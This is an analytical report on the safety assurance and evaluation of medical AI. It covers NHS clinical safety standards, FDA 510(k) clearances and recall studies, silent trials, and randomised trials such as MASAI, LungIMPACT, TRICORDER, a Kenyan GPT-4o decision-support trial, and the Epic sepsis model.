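In England, the law requires makers and health organisations to keep the kind of record an auditor needs. NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* explains that the DCB0129 standard applies to developers and DCB0160 to adopters, and that both groups must assess the technology's risks. The standards cover nearly any product that provides electronic information for care, a much wider group than medical devices. The government's AI and Digital Regulations Service advises makers that complying with ISO 14971 does not replace complying with DCB0129, because the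 NHS standard has obligations of its own.

For the collapsed-lung program, the maker would write one safety case under DCB0129, covering hazards such as a missed collapse, and could give it to every customer. Each hospital would write its own under DCB0160, because one might have no radiologist on site at night to read the scans the program prioritizes, and another might have an older scanner. A clinical safety officer, a clinician trained in digital safety, must carry out the assessment. Both the maker and the hospital must revisit their work when the product changes.

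This arrangement shares out the responsibility for safe deployment, which AMLAS places mostly on the manufacturer. It works only if hospitals do their half.

No central body monitors whether they do, so Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, sent freedom of information requests to all 239 NHS trusts and integrated care boards (regional planning bodies) in England. Of these, 204 replied and 178 gave a count of their digital products, which totalled 14,747. A product that ten hospitals use counts ten times, because each hospital needs its own assessment.

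| Safety cases on record | Share of products in use |
|---|---|
| Maker's and health organisation's | 17.3% |
| Maker's only | 8.7% |
| Health organisation's only | 4.6% |
| Neither | 70.1% |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because different numbers of organisations answered each question. The median organisation had 25.6% of its products fully covered, somewhat higher than the share across all products, so organisations with more products must have tended to do worse. Thirteen organisations, with up to 50 products each, reported that all their products had both safety cases, so full compliance is possible at a moderate scale.

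Oskrochi and colleagues estimate that more than 10,000 products in use lack any documented assurance. Organisations that answered every question reported 5,982 such products out of 8,536, and the researchers extrapolated roughly the same share to the rest. The organisations that couldn't answer may well have worse records, so the estimate is probably not too high.

### What a missing safety case means

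A missing document can mean that nobody assessed the product or that nobody kept the paperwork. One organisation wrote that suppliers should provide the maker's safety case by default, but that it neither asks for the document nor records it. Others used narrow definitions of which products to count, and one included only its five core record systems. Some trusts reported 3 products and one reported 1,115. Products that a trust leaves off its list are unlikely to have a safety case, so the true compliance rate could be lower than 17%.

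Old software accounts for part of the gap. A council of clinical safety officers has argued that systems that have run for many years without trouble probably carry less risk. Oskrochi and colleagues reply with QRISK2, a calculator that estimates a patient's risk of heart disease and stroke. A coding error in one supplier's version produced wrong scores from 2009 to 2016 and affected at least 260,000 people. This is a strong reply, because a wrong score looks just like a right one, so a lack of reported problems is weak evidence of safety. But the study lacks information on how dangerous each product could be, and a missing safety case matters far more for a prescribing system than for one that books appointments.

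The count also doesn't separate AI from other software. Hospitals might check AI products more carefully because they are new, or less carefully because few staff understand them. The same safety officers would check both kinds of product, and they have little time. A follow-up study, described in BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation*, found that trusts had the equivalent of 1.3 full-time safety officers on average. The average trust in the first study reported 107 products, which works out to about 82 per full-time officer, or fewer than three working days a year for each product. Comments from the organisations suggested that 1.3 was an overstatement, and some gave the role to a medical director or chief nurse who already had a full-time job.

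Ben Jeeves, chair of the safety officers' council, called the results "alarming" but not surprising, according to Digital Health's *More than 70% of NHS DHTs have no clinical safety assurance*. The consultancy 8fold Governance agrees that hospitals apply the standards inconsistently but thinks the debate has focused too much on the scale of non-compliance. This criticism is reasonable, because a hospital could quickly raise its score by copying another hospital's safety case. Oskrochi and colleagues did not assess the quality of the documents, though they mention lightly edited templates and safety cases that nobody updated after the system changed. Safety officers typically qualify after 9 to 12 hours of training, much of it online.

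### The 510(k) route

Researchers in the United States can't inspect hospitals' safety files in this way, but they can read the summaries that the FDA publishes for each device it authorises. The agency updated its list of AI devices on 4 September 2026. According to the vendor IntuitionLabs, the list then had 1,614 entries, the latest authorised on 29 June. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026) gives the same total. The true number of authorised AI devices is uncertain because the FDA finds them mainly by looking for AI terms in their public summaries or classifications, and it says the list is not comprehensive.

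Nearly all of these devices reached the market through the 510(k) route, named after a section of US device law. A maker on this route doesn't have to prove from scratch that its device is safe and effective. It has to show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, which is a similar device already legally on sale. The FDA's reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate.
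2. If it works differently, the differences must not raise new kinds of questions about safety or effectiveness.
3. If it does work differently, the maker's data must show that it is as safe and effective as the predicate.

These steps don't require the maker to test the device on new patients. For a program that reads X-rays, a comparison on stored scans may be enough. The FDA can ask for clinical data, and devices with no suitable predicate or with the highest risks go through other routes that usually require more evidence.

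The 510(k) route makes sense when similar designs fail in similar ways. If a new surgical clamp has the same shape and steel as an old one, the old one's record is evidence about the new one. Similarity is weaker evidence for learned models, because a model's design doesn't determine which patients it gets wrong. Even changing the random seed can change some patients' results, and two competing products trained on different hospitals' scans differ in far more than their seeds.

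Small losses can also add up. In a hypothetical example, the first program finds 90% of tumours, and each later one is two percentage points less sensitive than its predicate. If the FDA accepts the difference each time as within the uncertainty of the test, the fifth program after the first will find 80%. A reviewer might well object before then, but comparing each program with only its immediate predicate would not reveal the whole decline.

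The route is defensible because many AI devices do simple tasks, such as measuring the volume of an organ, and a clinical trial of each one would reveal too little to justify its cost. But the same route also admits programs whose mistakes can delay treatment.

Some of them may soon need no application. FDA's *CDRH New* (2026), a log of the agency's updates, lists a 16 September notice about exempting certain radiology software from the 510(k) requirement. The notice concerns programs that detect or diagnose disease and those that sort scans by urgency, which would include the collapsed-lung example. Without an application, researchers would have no public summary to read.

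### What the public files disclose

*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the files of 903 devices authorised up to August 2024. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used the same collection to study recalls, which are corrections or removals of marketed devices.

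| Clinical performance study in the public file | Devices | Later subject to a product recall |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 (56%) | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 (24%) | 17 (7.8%) |
| No information | 180 (20%) | 13 (7.2%) |

A regulatory file may report a study but give a hospital little information about it. Windecker and colleagues found that, of 13 recalled devices with a reported study, only 4 had files that described the study's design. One file gave results by sex and two gave results by age. Recalled devices may have had poorer files than other devices, but for most of these 13, a hospital could not have worked out whether the patients studied resembled its own.

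For *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) searched the FDA's database, a trial registry and the medical literature. Of 1,357 devices authorised by December 2025, Lunde could link 34 to a registered prospective trial, which follows patients forward from the start of the study. Twelve had posted results, and three had been studied for outcomes such as death or readmission to hospital. Most of the studies were observational, with small, uniform groups of patients that often left out vulnerable people.

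The title of Lunde's review is harsher than the evidence warrants. A program that outlines the heart on a scan can be useful if it saves time and draws the outline correctly, and its maker doesn't need to show that it reduces deaths. A search can also miss a study that was never registered or that used the product's earlier name. But for programs that influence urgent treatment, 3 out of 1,357 is very few, even if the search missed several times as many.

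Makers and regulators can respond that a short public summary is a poor guide to what the FDA reviewed. The FDA says that the summaries omit most of the information an application may contain, and that its reviewers evaluate whether the studies suit the device's intended use. Test data are often confidential, so a device may be well tested even if its public summary doesn't mention a study.

This reply works for the 180 devices whose files gave no information. It works less well for the 218 listed as having no clinical performance study, although their makers may still have tested the software in other ways. Lunde's search beyond the FDA's files also weakens the reply, since a maker with good results has an obvious reason to publish them. Even where the reply is right, the confidential data can reassure only the FDA, so a hospital that wants to know how many patients were in the test, and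 how many hospitals they came from, has to ask the maker.

### Do untested devices have more product recalls?

If clinical tests catch faults, devices that were not clinically tested should be recalled more often. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, looked for this pattern in 950 AI devices. In November 2024 they checked each device against the FDA's recall database. They used the device's public summary to classify its clinical validation as none, retrospective (on existing data) or prospective.

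They found 182 recall events affecting 60 devices, or 6.3% of the total.

| Cause given by the manufacturer | Recall events |
|---|---|
| Diagnostic or measurement error | 109 |
| Delay or loss of function | 44 |
| Physical hazard | 14 |
| Biochemical hazard | 13 |

About 43% of the events came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate reported for 510(k) devices in general. That figure is open to doubt because many AI devices had not been on sale long enough for a late recall, and because one problem could produce several events if it affected several devices. Lee and colleagues' survival analysis deals with both difficulties by following each device to its first recall and allowing for its time on the market. It estimates that 3.4% of devices have a recall in the first year, another 3.1% in the next two years and 1.7% in the two after that, so the risk does seem to be highest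 early on.

The main result is that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported validation as for devices with it (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). The odds are the number of devices with a recall divided by the number without a recall. If 4% of devices with reported validation had a recall, an odds ratio of 2.8 would mean that about 10% of the others did. The calculation adjusts for company type, medical specialty and whether the FDA cleared the device before or after the start of 2020.

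Tinglong Dai, one of the researchers, said that the "vast majority" of recalled devices had not been through clinical trials, according to MedTech Dive. This means little on its own because the vast majority of all AI devices haven't been through them either. The odds ratio is better evidence because it compares the two groups.

Lee and colleagues did not adjust for whether a device was pure software or included hardware. Hardware can overheat, leak or break, and testing the model would not prevent that. Ren and colleagues found that 12.1% of devices combining software with hardware had been recalled, compared with 2.1% of standalone software.

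An invented example shows how this difference could produce the link by itself. Suppose 12% of AI scanners and 2% of AI programs are recalled, whether or not they have a clinical study. There are 200 scanners, 50 of them with a study, and 600 programs, 400 of them with one. Recalls would then affect 22 of the 350 devices without a study (6.3%) and 14 of the 450 with one (3.1%), so the untested devices would have about twice the recall rate even though testing had no effect.

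Devices from publicly traded companies had an odds ratio of 5.9 for recall, about twice the ratio for missing validation. These companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recall events. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push them to launch too early. But many of the big scanner manufacturers are public companies, so the hardware effect could also explain this result. Large companies also sell to more hospitals, so their faults have more chances to appear, and they may have better systems for finding and reporting them.

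A device cleared in early 2020 had nearly five years in which it could be recalled, while one cleared in late 2024 had a few weeks. The odds ratio calculation pools the two. If files have become more or less likely to mention a study over those years, the difference in time on the market biases the comparison.

Ren and colleagues' analysis handles two of these problems better. They modelled the time from authorisation to recall and included the presence of hardware among more than 30 characteristics. The hazard ratio, which compares how quickly recalls occur in two groups, was 4.45 for the presence of hardware (95% credible interval 1.92 to 10.66) and 1.39 for devices whose files had no information on clinical studies (0.84 to 3.52). If the model is right, each interval contains the true value with 95% probability.

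In Ren and colleagues' data, the unadjusted odds ratios for recall are about 3 both for devices with no clinical study and for those whose files don't say whether there was one, close to Lee and colleagues' 2.8. The association is much weaker once the model adjusts for other characteristics. Among typical radiology devices with hardware and no reported safety problems, the model predicts that 3.7% of those with a clinical study will be recalled within a year, compared with 4.9% of those without one and 5.4% of those whose files don't say. The intervals around these predictions overlap almost entirely.

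Ren and colleagues describe missing information as one of the most significant factors in their model. They use a lenient standard, counting a characteristic as raising the risk if there is at least an 80% probability that its hazard ratio is above 1.

The adjustment may also have gone too far. The model adjusts for problems that users and manufacturers reported after release, such as unexpected device behaviour. If poor testing causes such problems and they lead to recalls, adjusting for them removes part of the effect the researchers wanted to measure. Their statistical method also pulls weak effects towards zero to avoid false alarms, and with only 43 recalled devices, a moderate effect could easily look weak. The study makes the causal claim less certain but does not refute it.

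The two studies cover largely the same devices, so they aren't separate confirmations of the raw link. *PROACTIVE-AI*, a tool that predicts recalls, isn't a separate confirmation either, because its developers built it on Lee and colleagues' dataset. The tool identifies the number of patients in clinical trials as the most influential factor, and its developers say this agrees with Lee and colleagues' result across two independent methods.

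A fairer comparison would include only standalone software and count only recalls for diagnostic errors, which a clinical test might have caught. Ren and colleagues' data contain just 14 recalled standalone software devices, even counting recalls for any cause, and that is too few to separate the effect of testing from other factors.

Lee and colleagues propose that the FDA either require prospective evaluation or issue clearances that lapse unless the maker supplies confirmatory data. The evidence from recalls is too weak to justify requiring prospective evaluation for every device. Conditional clearances are easier to defend, at least for programs that affect urgent care, because they let a useful product reach hospitals while requiring its maker to measure how well it works there.

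## Prospective studies and clinical trials

The value of a conditional clearance depends on the quality of the measurements the manufacturer then takes in hospitals. Researchers usually test a program in stages, each bringing it closer to decisions about real patients.

| Stage | What researchers do | What they can discover for the first time |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical association | Check that the output corresponds to a condition that matters for treatment | The program accurately predicts something that doesn't help the patient |
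| Accuracy elsewhere | Run the locked model on stored records from hospitals that supplied no training data | The model depends on one hospital's scanners or patients |
| Silent trial | Run the system on live data and hide its output from the people giving care | Data arrive late, incomplete or in the wrong format |
| Early supervised use | Let a few clinicians see the output while researchers watch | Clinicians trust it too much, ignore it or lose time to it |
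| Randomised trial | Compare care with and without the system, letting chance decide who gets which | Patients do better, worse or no differently |

The number of stages varies. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* sets out six stages for programs that help choose heart-rhythm drugs, ending with surveillance after release.

The clinical association can be weaker than it looks. One program for infants with swollen kidneys predicts "obstruction", but its developers counted a kidney as obstructed if a surgeon later operated on it. The program therefore predicts whether surgeons at one hospital will operate. If they operate too readily, a program that predicts their decisions perfectly will recommend too many operations.

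### A silent trial that caught a broken model

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) reports the results of testing a program at a children's hospital in Toronto. The program reads ultrasound images of swollen kidneys and estimates whether the swelling will go away by itself or need surgery. It had an AUC of 0.90 on images held back from the original dataset.

From August to December 2020, a research team ran the program on images from current clinic visits. The clinicians did not see the predictions and treated the infants as usual. The AUC fell to 0.50, which is no better than chance. At the chosen threshold, the program marked every kidney as obstructed.

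The team first suspected differences in the patients, who were younger than those in the training data and had a different balance of left and right kidneys. Telling the model each patient's age and whether the left or right kidney was imaged raised the AUC only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format, which was JPEG for the original images and PNG for the new ones. When the team converted the new images to JPEG, a model trained only on the original images reached 0.84. The team then retrained the model on both sets and ran a second silent trial on 202 new patients, where the AUC was 0.91 to 0.92.

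A test on more images from the same archive would have missed this fault, because they would have been in the old format. The second trial was also the right way to check the repair, because the team had found it by experimenting on data from the first. But only 28 patients in the second trial had an obstructed kidney, and they contributed 75 observations in total, so the final sensitivity of at least 97% is less certain than it appears. The program would still flag nearly half of the kidneys that don't need surgery.

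Most silent trials show smaller losses. *DEPLOYR* describes 12 models that predict laboratory results. Their AUCs were generally several percentage points lower on live data than on past data, possibly in part because some information in the research database wasn't available at the moment of prediction. The paper recommends using the silent results to make the final decision about whether to switch a model on.

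Hospitals can also use silent evaluation to choose a program's settings. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, researchers ran a chest X-ray program silently in NHS hospitals and used the results to configure it and prepare the hospital's safety case under DCB0160. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* reports that silent evaluation has received less attention than model development or formal trials. Researchers quoted in the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* want international guidelines for it.

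A silent trial can't show how clinicians respond to the output, because they never see it.

### Following bad advice and ignoring good advice

A clinician can follow a program's advice when it is wrong or overrule it when it is right. To isolate the first error, called over-reliance, researchers would give clinicians the same cases with correct advice, with deliberately wrong advice and with no advice. If more clinicians choose the wrong treatment after wrong advice than after none, the difference measures over-reliance. Evidence from live clinics is more realistic but harder to interpret.

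The most detailed evidence from working clinics comes from Penda Health, a private network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and can diagnose and prescribe on their own. In 2024, a tool called AI Consult let the officers press a button to have OpenAI's GPT-4o comment on their notes. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues asked doctors to review 1,469 of these visits.

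The doctors judged that the tool gave potentially harmful advice in 115 visits, most often by recommending an unsuitable drug. The officers appeared to adopt that advice fully in 25 of these visits and partly in 42, or 58% in total. The doctors also had safety concerns about the officers' own first notes in 547 visits, and the tool helped to remove or reduce a risk in 118 visits.

These figures suggest over-reliance but can't measure it, because some officers might have made the same harmful choice without the tool. The reviewers found no patient who was harmed as a result. Still, the officers caught fewer than half of the tool's harmful suggestions, so a safety case should not rely on clinicians to stop most of its errors.

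Penda Health then changed the tool to check notes automatically and show a green, yellow or red signal. Doctors reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts and rated 918 as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The doctors considered 716 of these 1,000 decisions unjustified. Since officers followed the advice fully in only 195 cases, most of the unjustified decisions must have involved disregarding at least part of it.

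The two reviews used different versions and selected visits differently, so they don't show that over-reliance disappeared. But a team that checks only for over-reliance could easily miss the benefit lost when users trust the AI too little.

### The randomised trial in Kenya

The red alerts came from a randomised trial of the new version, which Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues ran from April to July 2025 and reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to work with the tool and 51 to work without it. They randomised officers rather than patients because an officer who had learned something from the tool would probably also apply it to patients assigned to care without it.

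Researchers phoned 9,691 enrolled patients after 3 and 14 days without knowing which group each patient's officer was in. The main outcome was treatment failure, which included a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned transfer to more advanced care, and a missed diagnosis. Doctors who didn't know the patient's group judged each possible failure.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, however, the result favoured the tool, with an odds ratio of 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

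The likely reason is that the clinics contributed different proportions of patients to the two groups. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the group with the tool and 401 to the group without it, while another contributed 90 and 585. Adjusting for this is sensible, but an estimate that changes direction after adjustment is weak evidence of benefit. In absolute terms, the results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, which was ambitious for a tool that comments on notes.

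In the 2,000 notes that doctors reviewed, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with the tool (1.28 to 2.36). But officers could copy the tool's suggestions into the record, so the notes may have improved more than the care did. Spending on antibiotics was 15 US cents lower per patient, while running the model cost about 4 cents.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), an earlier study of nearly the same tool, reports a similar result across about 40,000 visits. Officers made fewer errors in diagnosis and treatment, but there was no significant difference in how patients said they were doing.

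Some benefits may take longer than two weeks to appear. Michigan Public (2026) reported that a clinical officer in Nairobi credited the tool with helping her notice an infant's heart murmur. She said she would otherwise have sent the child home, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. One story can't show how often this happens, but a trial with a 14-day follow-up could easily miss the value of such a diagnosis.

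### MASAI: AI in breast screening

The MASAI trial in Sweden was more than ten times as large and followed women for much longer. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). The AI program scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10 (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*). The program also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

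The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are breast cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of the last screening. Counting them is a good way to find out what a screening programme missed.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Large interval cancers (stage T2 or above) | 38 | 48 |
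| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that screening with AI is not worse than standard screening by more than a preset margin of 20%. The ratio of the interval-cancer rate with AI to the rate with standard screening was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The upper limit is just below 1.20, so the trial showed non-inferiority.

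The trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes 1, so AusDoc's headline overstates the result. The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it. In a group of this size, the true effect of AI could range from about 33 fewer interval cancers to 17 more.

The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031), but it needs careful interpretation because sensitivity here is the share of all known cancers that screening found. The figures imply that radiologists found about 338 cancers at screening with AI and 262 without, which matches the 29% increase reported in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. That is about 76 more cancers at screening, but only about 11 fewer interval cancers.

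Most of the additional cancers would therefore probably have stayed hidden for at least two years. Finding them early may save lives. But some breast cancers grow so slowly that they never cause harm, and women treated for those have surgery or radiotherapy they didn't need. Two years of follow-up can't show how many of the 76 would never have caused harm.

MASAI is nevertheless the strongest of these trials because it measured an outcome that matters to patients and compared entire screening workflows, rather than a program with a radiologist. Lund University also reports that radiologists had 44% less reading to do. A screening service with similar radiologists and equipment has good grounds for replacing most second readings with this system.

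### Two trials that found no benefit

The LungIMPACT trial tested a real program like the hypothetical one that moves urgent chest X-rays to the front of the queue. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) analysed 93,326 X-rays that family doctors had requested at five NHS trusts. The AI read X-rays every day but changed their order only on randomly chosen days.

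| Median time from X-ray | With prioritisation | Without prioritisation | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the radiology report | 34.1 hours | 47.0 hours | 0.85 (0.83 to 0.87) |
| To a CT scan | 53 days | 53 days | 0.97 (0.93 to 1.02) |
| To a lung cancer diagnosis | 44 days | 46 days | 0.98 (0.83 to 1.16) |

The ratios compare geometric means, a type of average, so they don't exactly match the medians. Patients got their reports sooner but waited just as long for everything that followed. Woznitza and colleagues think that the reports still arrived too late to change the next steps, and that hospitals lacked the capacity to report immediately and arrange further tests.

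An earlier trial supports this explanation. In *Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of X-rays of the chest* (2022), radiographers read the X-rays immediately, and the time to diagnosis fell by half. According to Woznitza and colleagues, patients in that trial could go directly to a same-day CT scan. A faster program helps little if patients still have to wait in the same queue for a scanner.

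The trial also showed how much extra work such a program can create. The AI and the radiologist disagreed about something on 28,261 X-rays. Experts reviewed 26,505 of these and found nothing that needed action in 81%. (The paper's abstract gives 6,750 X-rays with actionable findings, but this appears to include the 1,756 that nobody reviewed. The correct figure is 4,994.) Among the X-rays with a disagreement, the AI falsely flagged a collapsed lung 447 times and correctly flagged one 11 times. The overall share of correct alarms must be somewhat higher, because these counts leave out X-rays on which the AI and the radiologist fully agreed.

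Reordering the queue may have been the wrong use for this program. Of the 558 patients with lung cancer, 53 had X-rays that the radiologist reported as normal and the AI marked as abnormal. They waited a median of 106 days for a diagnosis. A second look at their X-rays might have helped some of them, but someone would also have had to check thousands of false alarms.

In the TRICORDER trial, the obstacle was that doctors rarely used the AI stethoscope being tested. *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)* (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which randomly assigned 205 British general practices, with more than 1.5 million registered patients, to receive the stethoscope or carry on as usual. After a year, practices with the stethoscope had 0.94 times the rate of new heart failure diagnoses of the others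 (0.86 to 1.02).

Doctors used the AI-enabled stethoscope for 12,725 examinations in practices with about 702,000 patients, or fewer than two examinations per 100 patients. Medcalf reports in *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions* that use declined in some practices because the device added steps and didn't fit well with their record systems.

Medcalf also reports that doctors diagnosed heart failure nearly twice as often in patients they examined with the device. This comparison is much weaker evidence than the randomised one because doctors listen to the hearts of people they suspect of having heart disease, and those patients would have had more diagnoses anyway. Statistical adjustment can remove only part of that difference.

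*Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* describes the same pattern in an English trial of screening for an irregular heartbeat. Doctors diagnosed a rhythm problem in 5.63% of high-risk patients offered AI-based screening and 4.93% of those not offered it, which is not a significant difference. Among patients who took the test, the figure was 9.41%. The review overstates this result by including the trial among seven in which AI "consistently improved diagnostic rates".

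### What the reviews of trials show

Nobody has a definitive count of randomised trials of medical AI, because reviewers define AI and medical use differently. The counts below also overlap, so adding them would count some trials more than once.

*Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Han, Acosta and colleagues) found 86 trials by 2024, most of them at a single centre. The main result was positive in 70 trials (81%), but it usually concerned how much disease doctors found or how well the program performed. *The Analytical Framework of Clinical Trials Evaluating Clinical Outcomes* summarises a review of 39 trials. Just under 60% took place at one site, a third reported how patients responded to treatment, and a fifth had a low risk of bias.

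Another review, *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, looked specifically for clinical and organisational outcomes and included 54 trials. The smallest had 20 participants and the largest covered 288,832 clinical interactions. The trials were too different for the reviewers to combine the results.

The number of generative AI trials has grown quickly. A review in late 2024 identified five published trials of language models in healthcare. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (Ko, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) found 73 generative AI trials by April 2026, with 24,150 participants in total and a median of 100 per trial. The Kenyan trial, published later, enrolled 40% as many people as those 73 trials combined.

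The reports on these trials often omit the information a safety reviewer would need most. Only 27 of the 74 reports (36.5%) fully described the program's errors, and 17 (23%) fully described the version tested. None explained how the researchers handled poor-quality input. *Reporting Quality of AI Intervention in Randomized Controlled Trials in Primary Care*, which covers 19 trials, also identifies error reporting as a weakness. A program error may not lead to an adverse event, because a clinician may catch it. But if researchers don't record when the program was wrong, they can hardly tell whether it contributed to a patient's injury.

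The high share of positive results deserves some suspicion. Small trials with disappointing results are less likely to reach a journal, and a program can easily improve a measure close to its own output. LungIMPACT, for example, would have been a success if its main outcome had been time to the report. The large trials above are too few to represent the whole field, but three of the four found no significant improvement in their main outcome, and the fourth was designed to show only that AI was not much worse.

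### Why trials of benefit rarely settle safety

Researchers choose a trial's size to detect the benefit they hope for, but serious harm is usually much rarer. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guidance on reporting randomised trials, states that such trials can't detect differences in uncommon or rare harms. For example, a trial would need roughly 47,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in serious injuries from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. It would need more if it randomised clinicians or hospitals instead of patients.

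In the Kenyan trial's main comparison, 14 patients with the tool and 17 without it died or were hospitalised. The odds ratio was 0.77, with an interval of 0.30 to 1.94, so the tool could have cut these events by two thirds or nearly doubled them. Independent reviewers attributed none of the events to the tool, which is somewhat reassuring, but it is hard to recognise a death that better advice would have prevented.

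*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* calls the tool "safe" in its abstract, but its discussion says that the lack of a difference should not be taken as evidence that the two kinds of care are equally safe. It adds that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in such rare events.

Researchers can choose a more common outcome, but they will usually learn less about harm from it. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) explains that the quality of a note is easier to link to a language model than death, which matters far more to patients but depends on many other things.

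Trials also take so long that the product may change before the results appear. MASAI enrolled its first women in April 2021 and published its interval-cancer results in January 2026. The Kenyan trial used a version of GPT-4o from May 2025. A newer model will probably give better advice on average, but it may make mistakes on different patients, and clinicians may trust it more, so the trial's estimate of harm may not apply to the newer model.

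The results also depend on where the trial took place. Penda Health already audited its officers' work and gave them regular feedback, so the tool may have had less to correct than it would in a rural clinic. It could also be more dangerous in a rural clinic if officers there have nobody to ask when its advice looks odd. LungIMPACT might have had a different result in hospitals with spare CT scanners.

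### Does every high-risk system need a trial?

Supporters of compulsory trials can point to two cases in which careful measurement without a randomised comparison would have led to the wrong conclusion. A hospital that introduced the LungIMPACT program and measured reporting times would have seen reports arrive 13 hours sooner and probably judged the program a success. A practice that looked only at patients examined with the AI stethoscope would have believed that the device nearly doubled the detection of heart failure.

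Opponents reply that trials are too slow for software that changes every few months and, as Innolitics argued, too expensive for small companies. Doctors aren't waiting for trial results. *Evaluation Frameworks for Predictive and Generative Oncology AI* cites American Medical Association figures showing that the share of US doctors using AI in their practice rose from 38% in 2023 to 81% in 2026, though this includes tools for paperwork and scheduling.

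The alternative is staged release. A hospital would start with a silent trial, then let a few clinicians use the system under supervision, and extend it to more departments only if the measurements stay within preset limits. This works well for errors that are frequent and quickly visible. Kwong and colleagues, for example, found without a randomised trial that their program was useless on new images. But staged release is poor at detecting rare or delayed harm, and it can't separate the program's effect from the effects of other changes in the hospital.

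Staged release can be combined with a randomised trial by randomising the order in which wards or hospitals get the system. In this design, called a stepped-wedge trial, all of them eventually get the system, and researchers compare those that already have it with those still waiting. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* describes a plan for such a trial at four hospitals. An independent board will review adverse events, and doctors at the hospitals' regular meetings on deaths and cardiac arrests can report any case where they suspect the system contributed.

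The plan describes the risk as minimal because the alarm is an addition to normal care, but nurses might check a patient less often if the alarm stays silent. The analysis of a stepped-wedge trial needs to account for any changes in season or staffing, because more wards have the system later in the trial.

Software makes other cheap designs possible. LungIMPACT turned prioritisation on for some days and off for others, and TRICORDER counted diagnoses from routine NHS records instead of following up 1.5 million people individually. Such designs weaken the objection about cost, but not the objection about rare harms.

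Requiring trials of simple tools, such as programs that measure an organ, would be wasteful. The case for a trial is much stronger when a program replaces a human check and its mistakes stay hidden. In breast screening, a missed cancer may not be discovered for two years, and by then a staged release could have reached hundreds of thousands of women.

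## Observation after release and control of changes

After a hospital starts using a program, its records contain the program's predictions and, eventually, the patients' outcomes. Researchers have used such records to check whether products still work as their makers described. The best-documented example is a sepsis alarm. Hundreds of American hospitals were already using it when independent researchers found that it missed most cases of sepsis.

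### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, the largest American supplier of electronic health records, released its sepsis model in 2018. The model scores each patient every 15 minutes from data in their record, and staff get an alert if the score passes a threshold the hospital chose. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published an evaluation of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, it raised an alert in 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Alerts are most useful when staff would otherwise act too late. Of the flagged patients with sepsis, 183 had not received antibiotics in time, and staff would have had to assess about 38 flagged patients to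 find each one.

Epic replied that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to catch as many cases as possible, and that each health system must set its own (quoted in Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). A higher threshold would have caused fewer false alarms, but it would have missed more than the 67% of cases missed at the researchers' threshold. The AUC does not depend on the threshold.

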